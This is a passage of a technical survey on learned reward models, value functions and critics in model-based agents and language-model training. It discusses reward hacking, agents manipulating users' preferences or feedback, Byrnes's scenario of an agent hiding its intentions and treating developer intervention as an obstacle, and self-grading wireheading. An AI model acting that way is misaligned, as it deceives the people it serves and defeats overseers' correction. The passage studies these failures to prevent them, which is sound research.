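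AssistanceZero did better than model-free reinforcement learning and imitation learning on the building task. In a study with human participants, its assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish their buildings. This is good evidence that planning with an uncertain reward can work at a useful scale. The task does not test feedback tampering, because the assistant has little to gain from changing what a builder with a fixed design wants. The method also depends on an accurate model of how people act, so designers still have to specify the likelihood.

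### People whose preferences change

All these designs assume that there is one intended reward to learn. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its version of a Markov decision process, the person has a state of mind $\theta$ that the AI's actions can change, and each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The designers must then decide which $R_\theta$ to use to evaluate each step.

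In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores being shown one at −100, but once he is convinced, he scores each further one at +100. If he scores each step according to his state of mind at that step, the total after three steps is $-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is therefore to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. Bob would disagree with his earlier self about which policy is best, and the mathematics does not determine whose judgment to use.

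Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each:

| Objective | Who judges each step | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person at that step | rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | the person at the end | ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | the person at the start | can lock in early preferences, and can still change the person |
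| Natural shifts | the person as they would have become without the AI | gives up on improving on that course, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time | the person at that step, but the AI may not alter how preferences develop | often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | the person now, looking one step ahead | still permits quick manipulation, and plans poorly |
| Privileged | one reward function chosen as correct | someone must choose it, and the AI may still push the person away from it |
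| ParetoUD | every reward function the person could have, each of which must fare at least as well as under inaction | often allows only inaction |

Several of the earlier designs reappear here. An agent that plans as if feedback had stopped comes close to optimizing the initial-reward objective within each plan. Counterfactual feedback comes close to natural shifts if the safe policy is to do nothing. Bayesian inference of a single $R^*$ assumes that one reward function is privileged, but a person whose preferences change may not have one.

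The initial-reward objective removes an AI's direct incentive to change someone's preferences, but the AI can still change them as a side effect. Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. An AI that serves his initial wish encourages him to write, because that is the best plan under his original preferences. This turns him into someone who scores his life at −10 per step, and the AI still keeps him writing.

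Shortening an agent's horizon only sometimes reduces its incentive to influence the person giving feedback. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of problems with two reward functions, that with a long enough horizon, real-time reward favours influence whenever the agent can earn more reward per step, on average, from the changed person. But clickbait earns clicks immediately and loses the user's trust later, so a recommender serves it when looking one step ahead but not when looking further. In a planner with a value function, reducing the planning depth $k$ does not shorten the agent's effective horizon, because $\hat v$ still estimates the reward from everything that follows.

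The examples are tiny, and the conclusions about Bob depend on the numbers chosen for him, but the examples do prove that each objective can fail. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI knows every reward function and how each action changes it, so better inference would not resolve the disagreement.

### A reward network that users adjust

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed a way to combine user feedback with other rewards. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurable quantities such as health metrics, exam results, profit or energy use. A neural network would compute a single reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. The network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken if the user wants to get fitter, or return exam results if the user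 wants to learn Spanish.

The user would also report how satisfied they are, and this feedback would tune the network. Silver and Sutton describe two levels of optimization, in which the agent optimizes the measured signals and the system adjusts the choice of signals to optimize the user's feedback. A little human data could guide a great deal of learning, and the adjustments could correct a badly chosen reward. In a podcast, Silver applied this to the example of an AI that covers the world in paperclips. He said the system would change its combination of signals once the paperclips began to distress people. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that much research remained.

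Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn in this way but argues that the plan for its rewards would fail. An agent that maximizes steps on a fitness tracker can attach the tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. If the reward includes signs of happiness or distress, the agent can coerce or alter people until they give the right signs. He imagines the reward network setting weights for 100 signals, and calls the set of options a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every combination leads a capable agent to do something dangerous, choosing cleverly among them does not help.

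How the objection applies depends on which reward the planner uses for the future, which the proposal doesn't specify. If the planner predicts the satisfaction that users will report, it is in the same position as the agent that goes to the fool, and a report from a user under pressure counts as much as one from a happy user. If it plans with the present network and ignores later tuning, it gains nothing by extracting praise, but it can still use the paint shaker until someone notices. If it plans with the present network and foresees the tuning, it has a reason to prevent that tuning.

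Silver's answer about paperclips relies on the user noticing in time and remaining able to object. Byrnes grants that this works for present systems, where developers train an agent, see what it does wrong, change the reward and try again. He expects it to fail once an agent can plan well enough to treat the developers' intervention as an obstacle and hide its intentions until they can't intervene. He supports his claim that every combination of signals is dangerous with examples rather than a proof, and the claim assumes very strong optimization. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists, though he says nobody has found one. But Silver's proposal gives no reason to think that tuning the reward by user satisfaction would find it, and an agent that can affect the satisfaction reports can influence the tuning.

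Byrnes also considers giving the agent only short-term goals, such as improving the user's fitness over the next hour. That would remove most of the benefit of coercing anyone, but it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want such agents for.

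## What a safety analysis has to check

Byrnes divides the problem of getting a model-based agent to do what its designers want into two parts. The outer problem is whether the reward signal $R$ matches the intended reward $R^*$. The inner problem is whether the value function $\hat v$ correctly predicts the sum of future rewards from $R$. An agent that learns its reward also has a reward model $\hat r$, which can differ from both $R$ and $\hat v$.

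### The gaps between four quantities

The inner problem divides differently in different agents. In a Dreamer agent, $\hat v$ is trained only on the scores from $\hat r$, so an error in $\hat v$ comes from an error in $\hat r$ or from a failure to fit $\hat v$ to those scores. In MuZero, $\hat r$ and $\hat v$ are both trained on observed rewards, so either can be wrong while the other is right.

| Gap | Example of a failure | A test that could find it | What the test can miss |
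|---|---|---|---|
| $R^*$ and $R$ | the sensor pays for crushed parcels | people examine the results of the agent's best-paid behaviour | damage that people cannot see, and plans the agent has not yet tried |
| $R$ and $\hat r$ | glare makes an empty crate look like a delivery | testers visit the states that the planner rates highest and compare predicted with received reward | states that are too dangerous to visit or exist only in the world model |
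| $\hat r$ and $\hat v$ | the corridor keeps its old value after the owners cut the reward at the door | testers score the same states at several planning depths | errors that both estimates share |
| $R$ and $\hat v$ | the value function overrates the state where the plan stops | testers let the agent act from a state and add up the rewards it receives | rewards after the trial ends, and states the policy never reaches |

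Only examining the results involves $R^*$, so the other three tests cannot detect the crushed parcels. Comparing $\hat r$ with $\hat v$ also does not show which of them is wrong. In the left-right example, either repair made them agree.

The gap between $\hat r$ and $R$ and the gap between $R$ and $R^*$ can add up or cancel. In any state, the distance from $\hat r$ to $R^*$ is at most the sum of these two gaps, but it can be smaller. Suppose the reward model has learned from intact parcels and predicts 0 for a crushed one, where the sensor gives a reward of 10 and $R^*$ is 0. The two gaps cancel, so changing the prediction to match $R$ would make this agent worse.

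When human feedback takes the place of $R$, people may reward a means as though it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example in which even slightly conflating the two leads to severe misalignment. The same problem can arise in the warehouse. Let $\gamma = 0.99$, and suppose people approve of heading for the door, so that $\hat r$ adds 0.2 for every step the robot spends in the corridor. Staying there forever scores $0.2/(1-0.99) = 20$. Going on to deliver the parcel scores $0.2 + 0.99 \times 10 = 10.1$, so the robot stays.

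The mistaken bonus is only 2% of the reward for a delivery. Comparing $\hat r$ with the feedback would not reveal the mistake, because people did approve of those steps. Checking the value function against $\hat r$ would not reveal it either, because a value of 20 for the corridor is consistent with $\hat r$. Someone watching the robot would notice the problem at once, but watching might not be enough for a plan with slower or less visible effects.

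### How errors add up with depth

Testers usually measure errors in $\hat r$ and $\hat v$ separately, but the planner acts on a score that combines them. Assume for now that the world model is exact. Let $\varepsilon_R$ be the largest error of the reward model for any state and action, and $\varepsilon_V$ the largest error of the value function. Subtracting a plan's true value from its score at depth $k$ leaves

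$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i\big[\hat r(s_i,a_i) - r(s_i,a_i)\big] + \gamma^k\big[\hat v(s_k) - V(s_k)\big],$$

where $r$ and $V$ are the true reward and value. Each reward error is at most $\varepsilon_R$ in size, and the value error is at most $\varepsilon_V$. Since $1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} = (1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$, the score is wrong by at most

$$\varepsilon_R\,\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^k\,\varepsilon_V.$$

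*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) proves this bound, using $R^*$ for the true reward and $\varepsilon_Q$ for the value error. The subscript is $Q$ because the paper's value function rates state-action pairs.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon_R = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon_V = 2$, the bound is about 2.8 at a depth of 10 and 7.1 at a depth of 100. The reward model accounts for 35% of the bound at depth 10 and 90% at depth 100, so an audit of the value function alone would miss that share of the possible error.

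Greater depth raises the bound in this example, but it can also lower it. The bound is a weighted average of $\varepsilon_V$ and $\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$, and the weight shifts from the first to the second as $k$ grows. Here $\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$ is 10, so the bound rises with depth as long as $\varepsilon_V$ is below 10. If $\varepsilon_V$ were 20, the bound would fall from 19.0 at a depth of 10 to 13.7 at a depth of 100. Opryshko and colleagues expect the value error to be the larger one in their setting, because they score policies that the value function was not trained on.

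Testers therefore have to cover every planning depth the agent uses, including the varying depths of TD-MPC and tree search. The chosen plan can also be worse than an alternative by twice the bound on the error for a single plan. At a depth of 100, where the bound is 7.07, a planner that overrates one plan by 7.07 and underrates another by the same amount can choose a plan that is worse by 14.1.

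The two errors in the formula are maxima over all states, so no test set can establish them. The worst error found in testing is only a lower bound on $\varepsilon_R$.

### When the world model is wrong too

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) keeps the reward exact and studies errors in the transitions. It calls a world model exploitable if some pair of policies ranks in opposite orders in the model and the real environment. If the agent can vary its action probabilities continuously, every imperfect world model is exploitable unless all policies rank exactly the same in both or have equal value in the model. The theorem also covers errors in a reward function when the transitions are exact. An analysis therefore cannot expect to show that a learned model never reverses a ranking, but it can try to limit how serious the reversals are.

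For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper gives such a limit. Let $p$ be the largest share of probability that the world model assigns to the wrong next states, and $g$ the size of reversal that the designers can tolerate. The safe horizon is

$$H = \frac{(1+g) + \sqrt{(1-g)^2 + 4g/p}}{2}.$$

If $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most $H$, no policy can beat another by more than $g$ in the world model and lose to it by more than $g$ in the environment. With $g = 1$, the model can put about 1.2% of the probability on the wrong outcomes at $\gamma = 0.9$, but only about 0.01% at $\gamma = 0.99$. Making the horizon ten times longer thus requires a world model about 120 times as accurate. The result holds for finite sets of states and actions. It describes the worst case, so a typical error of the same size may do much less harm.

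### Vetoing training updates

Opryshko and colleagues use the combined score of $\hat r$ and $\hat v$ to check what an agent learns. Their method, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), applies the idea behind current-reward planning to training data. The agent does not plan its actions. It is a standard model-free learner, either DDQN, which chooses among a few discrete actions, or TD3, which controls simulated robots. MCVL adds a reward model and decides which experiences may enter the agent's replay buffer:

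1. Before the main training, the reward model and the value function learn from a seed dataset that contains no reward hacking.
2. The agent takes a step and receives a reward. If $\hat r$ predicted that reward closely, the step enters the buffer without a check.
3. Otherwise, MCVL makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of updates, by default 5,000 in the gridworlds. One copy trains on the buffer alone, and the other also trains on the new step in every batch.
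4. MCVL lets both copies act from the same starting states in a transition model, and scores their behaviour with the agent's present $\hat r$ and $\hat v$.
5. If the copy that learned from the new step scores at least as high, the step enters the buffer. Otherwise, MCVL discards it and resets the environment.
6. The real agent and its reward model then train on the buffer, so later checks use updated estimates.

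Suppose the warehouse robot bumps into the parcel counter and receives a reward of 10 without making a delivery. Its reward model predicted 0, and the mismatch triggers a check. MCVL compares a copy of the robot that trains on this step, and learns to bump the counter, with a copy that doesn't and keeps delivering parcels. The current reward model, $\hat r$, gives 0 for bumping the counter and 10 for each delivery, so it scores the second copy higher and MCVL discards the step. An ordinary learner would have stored the step and learned to bump the counter.

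The guarantees depend on the accuracy of the score. If the score of each copy is within $\varepsilon$ of its true return under $R^*$, the errors can distort the comparison by at most $2\varepsilon$. MCVL therefore rejects every step that would lower the true return by more than $2\varepsilon$ and accepts every step that would raise it by more than $2\varepsilon$. These guarantees apply to each step separately and do not limit the total loss from thousands of accepted steps.

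In the gridworlds, the discount is 0.95 and the scored rollouts last 30 steps. The error bound is therefore $\varepsilon = 15.7\,\varepsilon_R + 0.21\,\varepsilon_V$, so the worst-case guarantee depends mostly on the reward model. The comparison is probably more reliable than the bound implies, because the same estimates score both copies and many of their errors cancel.

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on seven tasks, each with a flaw in the reward signal:

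| Task | Flaw in the reward signal |
|---|---|
| Box Moving | a cell pays +5, but collecting it repeatedly moves the box the wrong way |
| Absent Supervisor | a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present |
| Tomato Watering | a bucket makes every tomato look watered |
| Rocks and Diamonds | a switch raises the reward for a rock from −1 to +10 |
| Reacher | a robot arm gets +50 for holding its tip in a hidden region for 15 steps |
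| Ant | hard contact with the ground at speed inflates the reward |
| HalfCheetah | running fast with the front of the body low inflates the reward |

The seed data for the four gridworlds came from versions without the flaw. Random behaviour was enough for the three robot tasks because it hardly ever triggered the flaw. Over ten runs per task, the ordinary learners exploited the flaws. In all seven tasks, MCVL ended up performing the intended task about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. In a version of Box Moving where the +5 did not interfere with the task, MCVL rejected nothing and learned the best policy.

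A simpler method did nearly as well. The experimenters froze the reward model after the seed data, trained the agent on its predictions instead of the observed rewards, and admitted every step. This agent matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from training the reward model on clean data, with or without the veto. The veto mattered most in Absent Supervisor, where the agent with the frozen model failed badly. In one run of Ant, that agent exploited errors in the frozen $\hat r$, and its predicted return rose far above what the robot could earn while its true performance collapsed. The comparison in Tomato Watering is not fair because only MCVL had a separate transition model.

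Another variant compared the policy before and after a single training update, without training copies any further. It did not reliably prevent hacking, because the policy changed only after the value function had begun to favour the hack. By then the reward model favoured it too, so neither estimate could be used to detect the problem. Training the copies for longer shows how a new experience would change the policy while the estimates used to evaluate that change are still sound.

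The length of the scored rollouts also mattered. In early trials with short rollouts, a hacking policy that stayed in place sometimes scored higher than the honest policy, because the honest policy had to cross several low-reward states before reaching a good one. Longer rollouts fixed this.

MCVL has several practical limits:

- **Seed data.** Without pretraining, MCVL did no better than the ordinary learner in Box Moving, although 300 training steps on clean data were enough there. If the reward model has already learned to value a loophole, MCVL will not veto steps that exploit it.
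- **Changes in appearance.** Raising the number of supervisors on the screen from one to ten changed nothing about the task, but it made the predicted rewards inaccurate and the detection of hacking less consistent.
- **Computing time.** Training took 1.8 times as long on Reacher and 4.2 times as long on HalfCheetah as with the ordinary learner.
- **Transition model.** In Tomato Watering, the method worked only when the experimenters supplied a model that tracked the real tomatoes and ignored the bucket's illusion. The main experiments used the true dynamics to score the copies. Only Box Moving had a test with a learned transition model, which succeeded.

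MCVL's rule can also reject correct updates. Suppose the robot's reward model predicts 2 at the door, as in the earlier example, but the robot receives 10 when it first goes through. The copy that trains on this step turns right at the junction. The current estimates give that turn 1.62 and the left turn 2, so MCVL discards a true and valuable discovery. The $2\varepsilon$ guarantee permits this because the reward model's error at the door makes $\varepsilon$ large. MCVL could reject a deliberate correction by the owners in the same way. It needs a reward model that already recognizes progress, and it cannot distinguish a reward the designers intended from a malfunction when both contradict what the agent has learned.

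### Whether a separate reward model is easier to inspect

Researchers can query a separate reward model without letting the agent act, as in the proposed test with the parcel counter. Such queries helped in the MCVL experiments. Opryshko and colleagues traced the trouble with ten supervisors to wrong predicted rewards, and in the bad Ant run the predicted return was higher than any robot could achieve.

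Judging a whole reward model is harder than spotting one bad prediction. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why the obvious methods are inadequate. Testing the model on a fixed set of situations is not enough, because an agent that optimizes $\hat r$ moves away from those situations. The numerical difference between two reward functions can also mislead. If one function is 0.001 times the true reward and the other is −0.001 times it, they are almost equal in every state but reward opposite behaviour. Researchers can instead train an agent on $\hat r$ and measure its true return, but this takes a lot of computation, and a poor result may come from the agent's training rather than the reward model.

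A good result can also mislead. *LEMUR* (2026), which presents a method for learning several objectives from preferences, points out that an agent's return does not show whether the reward model has recovered what people want or merely correlates with it in the states visited. It also warns that a reward model can rank single states well and still rank whole behaviours wrongly.

Researchers have therefore developed distances that compare reward functions directly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, which converts both functions to a standard form that removes potential-based shaping, then computes the correlation $\rho$ between them. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for perfect opposition. EPIC computes the standard form by averaging rewards over transitions between arbitrary states, including transitions that cannot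 occur. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that this requires evaluating a learned reward model outside its training data, where its outputs are inaccurate.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10-by-10 grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, although an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. The paper proposes a distance measure for reward functions that works better when the data cover few transitions.

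The distances in *STARC* take the environment's dynamics into account. Skalse and colleagues prove that they limit, from above and below, how much true return an agent can lose in the worst case by optimizing the wrong reward function. One of their standard forms is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big],$$

which is the inconsistency of a step, averaged over next states and computed with the exact values of a fixed policy. Judging $\hat r$ this way requires an accurate value function for $\hat r$. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that computing one in a large environment can cost about as much as training an agent.

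More recent work uses the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to compare how two reward functions rank whole trajectories. It is 1 if the rankings match and −1 if they are reversed. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) prefers it to training an agent because it tests the ranking of all sampled trajectories, not only those at the top. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), five ways of learning a reward scored between −0.01 and 0.63 on a simulated humanoid that had to stand up. On a running robot they scored between 0.02 and 0.88, and the method that did best on the humanoid came fourth. These scores cover trajectories from training, so the reward model could be less accurate for new behaviour that a planner finds.

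All these comparisons require the true reward function. Researchers can use them to test a training method on tasks where they know the reward, but nobody can compute the distance from $\hat r$ to the intended reward for a task like tidying a kitchen.

Reading $\hat r$ directly can also mislead. In the earlier warehouse example, suppose the shaped reward uses $\gamma = 0.9$ and potentials of 5 in the corridor and 10 at the door. Entering the corridor earns $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, walking to the door earns $0.9 \times 10 - 5 = 4$, and delivering the parcel earns $10 - 10 = 0$. Someone who inspected these numbers might conclude that the designers wanted the robot to walk and did not care about parcels, although the shaped reward leads to the same plans as the original. Nyanhongo and colleagues therefore recommend removing shaping before interpreting a reward. They also mention a 2019 method by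 Russell and Santos that checks whether explanations of a reward model's individual outputs are consistent with an explanation of the whole model.

However, removing the shaping can hide a fault in a planner. EPIC and the STARC distances treat a shaped reward and the original as identical, so a distance of zero rules out a fault in $\hat r$ only if the agent's values match $\hat r$ itself, including any shaping.

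How much testers learn from inspecting $\hat r$ also depends on how much of a plan's score comes from it. When a planner looks only a few steps ahead and $\gamma$ is near 1, most of the score comes from the value function, so the reward model is easy to query but has little direct influence on what the planner does. The reward model has more influence in a Dreamer agent, because the value function is learned from it. For either agent, testers can also check the combined score by comparing the scores of the plans the search selects at each depth with people's judgments of the outcomes.

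## How much of this applies to language models

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Researchers treat writing as a decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token. The next state is the current state with the new token added, so predicting it requires no learned world model. In most training, the only reward comes at the end of the response, and $\gamma$ is 1.

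### Reward models and critics in training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model fitted to people's comparisons scores each finished response. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also trains a value network, called a critic, to predict the final score from a partial response. The critic is this setting's $\hat v$. PPO then makes a token more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the simplest version, the advantage of the token chosen in state $s_t$ is

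$$A_t = R - \hat v(s_t).$$

If the critic gives a half-written proof a 60% chance of success and the finished proof is correct, the advantage is 0.4. After training, the language model normally chooses tokens without using the reward model or the critic.

In mathematics and programming, a program that checks answers can replace the reward model. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in *EVPO*. The training system has query access because the program can score any finished answer.

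Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the critic too. The model writes several responses to one prompt, and GRPO compares each reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

If two of eight responses are correct, every token in those two gets an advantage of 1.73, and every token in the other six gets −0.58. A good step in a failed response therefore gets the same penalty as the mistake that made it fail. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), methods without a critic have become the default for language models.

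| Arrangement | Source of reward | Source of value | Use at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with human feedback | reward model | critic | neither |
| PPO on checkable tasks | program | critic | neither |
| GRPO on checkable tasks | program | group average, for the prompt only | neither |
| Search at run time | reward model or program | learned score for unfinished text | whichever the search uses |

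### What changes without a planner

Several earlier problems cannot arise in a deployed model that runs no search. Its choice cannot change with planning depth, and it cannot count the same future reward twice by adding $\hat v$ to an advantage function. Current-reward planning has no direct counterpart, because no component of the model scores imagined futures with a reward function. With GRPO and a checking program, training also uses no $\hat r$ or learned $\hat v$, so there is no disagreement between them to measure.

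Errors in a critic also do less harm than errors in a planner's value function. In the simplest version of PPO, the critic's estimate is the same whichever token the model picks next. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Privy to the Foil*, give the standard argument that such an estimate leaves the average update unchanged. The probabilities of all tokens sum to 1, so

$$\hat v(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \hat v(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

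A bad critic makes updates noisier, but it does not draw the model towards states that the critic overrates. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* adds that no existing method trains a language model to maximize its critic's estimates directly, partly because of the compute required.

Reward models have no such protection. Training does maximize $\hat r$, so over-optimization remains a problem, as does any difference between $R$ and $R^*$. A model can also learn to mislead the people who rate it. Turner's argument that reward need not become an agent's goal applies more directly to language models than to planners, since PPO and GRPO are policy gradient methods. But a language model can still plan in its written reasoning and consider how a scorer will judge its work. Testers can read that reasoning, but the agent contains no separate reward model for them to query.

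### A reward model used as a critic

PPO often mixes the critic's later estimates into the advantage, and then the critic can bias training. The general formula is

$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l \delta_{t+l},$$

where $\delta$ is the inconsistency of a step, as defined earlier. With $\lambda = 1$ the sum reduces to $R - \hat v(s_t)$. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a common setting, it depends heavily on how the critic rates the next few tokens.

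Developers often started the critic as a copy of the reward model, since both networks turn a response into a number. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that this ruined training on long mathematical solutions. The reward model had learned to score only finished responses, and it gave lower scores to less complete text. A critic should instead predict the final reward, and that prediction may be high even after a few lines.

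For example, suppose the critic's score rises evenly from 0 to 0.5 over 100 tokens, the final reward averages 0.5, and no token affects the outcome, so every true advantage is 0. With $\lambda = 0.95$, however, the average estimated advantage is about 0.10 for the first token and 0.04 for a token ten places from the end. Yuan and colleagues blame this bias towards early tokens for the shrinking responses and falling accuracy they saw.

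They first trained the critic on the outcomes of a fixed policy. They also set $\lambda$ to 1 in the critic's targets, because at 0.95 a reward 100 tokens later keeps only 0.6% of its weight. Together, the changes raised PPO's score on a mathematics competition from 5.6 to 49.0, and *VAPO* (2025) adopted both. The problem they fixed is a clear case of mistaking reward for value, and it hurt performance even though the system had no planner.

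### How accurate critics are

Researchers can test a critic by restarting the language model from a partial response many times and comparing the critic's estimate with how often the model succeeds. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues did this in *VinePPO* (2024) with 256 continuations per step, which keeps the standard error below about 0.03. The critic of a 7-billion-parameter model eventually came within 0.05 of the measured value 65% of the time. But for most of training, it did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

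The same work found that the critic's explained variance, the share of the variation in final rewards that it predicts, was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a good critic. The two results are compatible. If the model solves half of its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, a critic that only recognizes which problems are easy explains 81% of the variance, even though it gives every step of a solution the same score.

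VinePPO replaces the critic with the average result of nine continuations from each step. In effect, it rolls plans out to the end, as a planner can when it has an exact world model and query access to the reward. It reached higher test accuracy than PPO and matched PPO's best result in as little as a third of the computing time, even though it had to generate the extra continuations.

Later measurements broadly agree. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared critics with the group average on about 5,000 partial solutions by a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On unseen data, the better critic had an average error of 0.161, against 0.164 for the group average. The reference values came from only 20 continuations, so part of both errors comes from noise in those values. Even so, the critic's predictions clustered tightly around the group average.

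Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, call this failure value flattening: the true chance of success jumps within a response while the critic's estimate barely moves. One cause they propose is that PPO gives every token in a response the same target, $R$. For a response of $T$ tokens with an average prediction of $\bar v$, the squared error splits into two parts:

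$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (\hat v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t(\hat v_t - \bar v)^2.$$

The second part penalizes any variation in the critic's predictions across a response. In a successful response, predictions of 0.2 and then 0.8 give a loss of 0.34, while 0.5 at both points gives 0.25. With unlimited data and a flexible enough critic, the correct values would still minimize the total loss, because most responses that pass through the first point fail. The penalty therefore matters because real training falls short of those conditions. Li and colleagues also point out that neighbouring states share nearly all their text, so updates from those states push the critic in similar directions. Training the critic on three well-separated points per response reduced its error by 11% to 36%, depending on the point in the response.

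Liang and colleagues gave the critic more information instead. Alongside the partial response, it usually saw one successful and one failed attempt at the same problem, each with its label. They checked both kinds of critic against 256 continuations per state:

| Measure | Ordinary critic | Critic with labelled attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error near the end of a response | 0.15 | 0.05 |
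| Ranks text from a successful response above text from a failed one, near the end | 78% | 94% |
| Picks the best partial response, near the end (0% is chance) | 15% | 50% |
| Correlation with step-to-step changes in value, for the main kinds of step | near 0 | about 0.2 |

The extra information also improved the language model itself. The smaller of two models rose from 43.5% to 50.3% in average accuracy on five mathematics tests. *Le Critique* (2026) likewise found that critics with privileged information explained more variance in every environment tested. But a correlation of 0.2 is still weak. The labelled attempts also come from training, where a program can mark them, and a deployed system would not normally have them for a new problem.

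A critic can be worth keeping despite these flaws. Pan and colleagues found that PPO beat GRPO on two grid puzzles and a web-shopping task, with success rates of 31% against 16%, 61% against 23%, and 25% against 14%. On mathematics, GRPO was slightly ahead, at 37.9% against 37.3%. They prove that, under their assumptions, a critic reduces noise exactly when its explained variance is positive. Their method switches to the group average whenever it is not, and it beat both PPO and GRPO on all four tasks.

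*T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, keeps a full-size critic. In some of its runs, a higher learning rate for the critic raised explained variance from −39 to +0.11. At −39, the variance of the critic's errors was 40 times that of the rewards it was predicting. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) proposes critics that write text before giving a score and reports that they outperform ordinary critics over long training. Inaccurate values are therefore likely to become a problem again as developers train agents on longer tasks.

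### Correct steps and promising steps

Process reward models score each step of a response. Some estimate whether a step is correct. Others learn from continuations and estimate how often the language model reaches the right answer after that step. This second estimate is a value, even though the network is called a reward model.

Whether a step is correct and how often the language model succeeds after it can differ greatly. A correct step can lead into a calculation that the model almost never finishes, and the model may usually notice and repair a wrong step. Chen and colleagues say that process reward models mainly verify reasoning and do not explicitly estimate state value. That describes reward models trained on correctness labels better than those trained on continuations. Success rates also go out of date when the language model improves, as any value does when the policy changes,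 but correctness labels stay valid.

Mistaking one kind of score for the other leads to wrong totals. If a trainer adds up chances of success as if they were rewards, a ten-step solution that scores 0.8 at every step earns 8, while a two-step solution that scores 0.9 at every step earns 1.8, so training favours adding unnecessary steps. Multiplying the scores gives the probability that the whole solution is correct if each score is the probability that its step is correct given that the earlier ones are. But if the scores are chances of success that rise from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, their product is 0.315, even though success is certain by the last step.

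A trainer can safely reward each step by how much it changes the chance of success. This is potential-based shaping with the chance of success as the potential, so the intermediate values cancel and unnecessary steps add no reward. The guarantee assumes that the estimates of that chance are accurate and that the trainer counts the final reward only once.

### Search at run time

Some systems do consult a learned score while they answer. Best-of-$n$ sampling scores only finished answers, so it needs no value function. A search that chooses between unfinished answers needs an estimate of what will follow, so the earlier conclusions about $\hat v$ and planning depth apply. *rStar-Math* (Guan et al., 2025) searches through solution steps with a "process preference model" trained on pairs of better and worse steps. It ranks each step by how well continuations from that step turned out, so this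 model also learns about value.

The measurements above suggest that an ordinary PPO critic would guide such a search badly. If the critic ranks five next steps little better than chance, a search that always takes the top-ranked step will choose almost at random, and comparing more steps will mostly find larger overestimates. In PPO, the same errors would mainly have added noise. Like other planners whose value function describes a weaker policy, the search would also tend to underrate positions from which it could recover.

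Search over written reasoning still has an advantage over search in the physical world, because its transitions are exact and it can return to any earlier text. An agent that books flights must instead predict what a website will do. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao and colleagues (2023) used a language model both to propose actions and to predict the resulting states, then searched through the predictions. The score used in the search could include the model's own evaluation of its steps.

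In such an agent, errors in imagined states matter again. Suppose it imagines that the "confirm" button leads to a refundable ticket, which is worth 10 to the user, but the real ticket is non-refundable and worth 2. A reward model that values both tickets correctly still gives the plan a score of 10. Asking people to rate the imagined page would not help, because they would also give it 10. If one network both imagines the page and scores the plan, the same error about the airline can affect both steps, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the plan is good.

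### Models that grade their own work

When a model's own grade determines its reward, raising the grade is easier than improving the work. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) states this as a lemma. If one action always gives the maximum reward of 1 and honest work gives at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$, then that action is better than honest work by at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ in every state, whatever the discount factor. The lemma describes the optimal policy but does not show whether training will find it.

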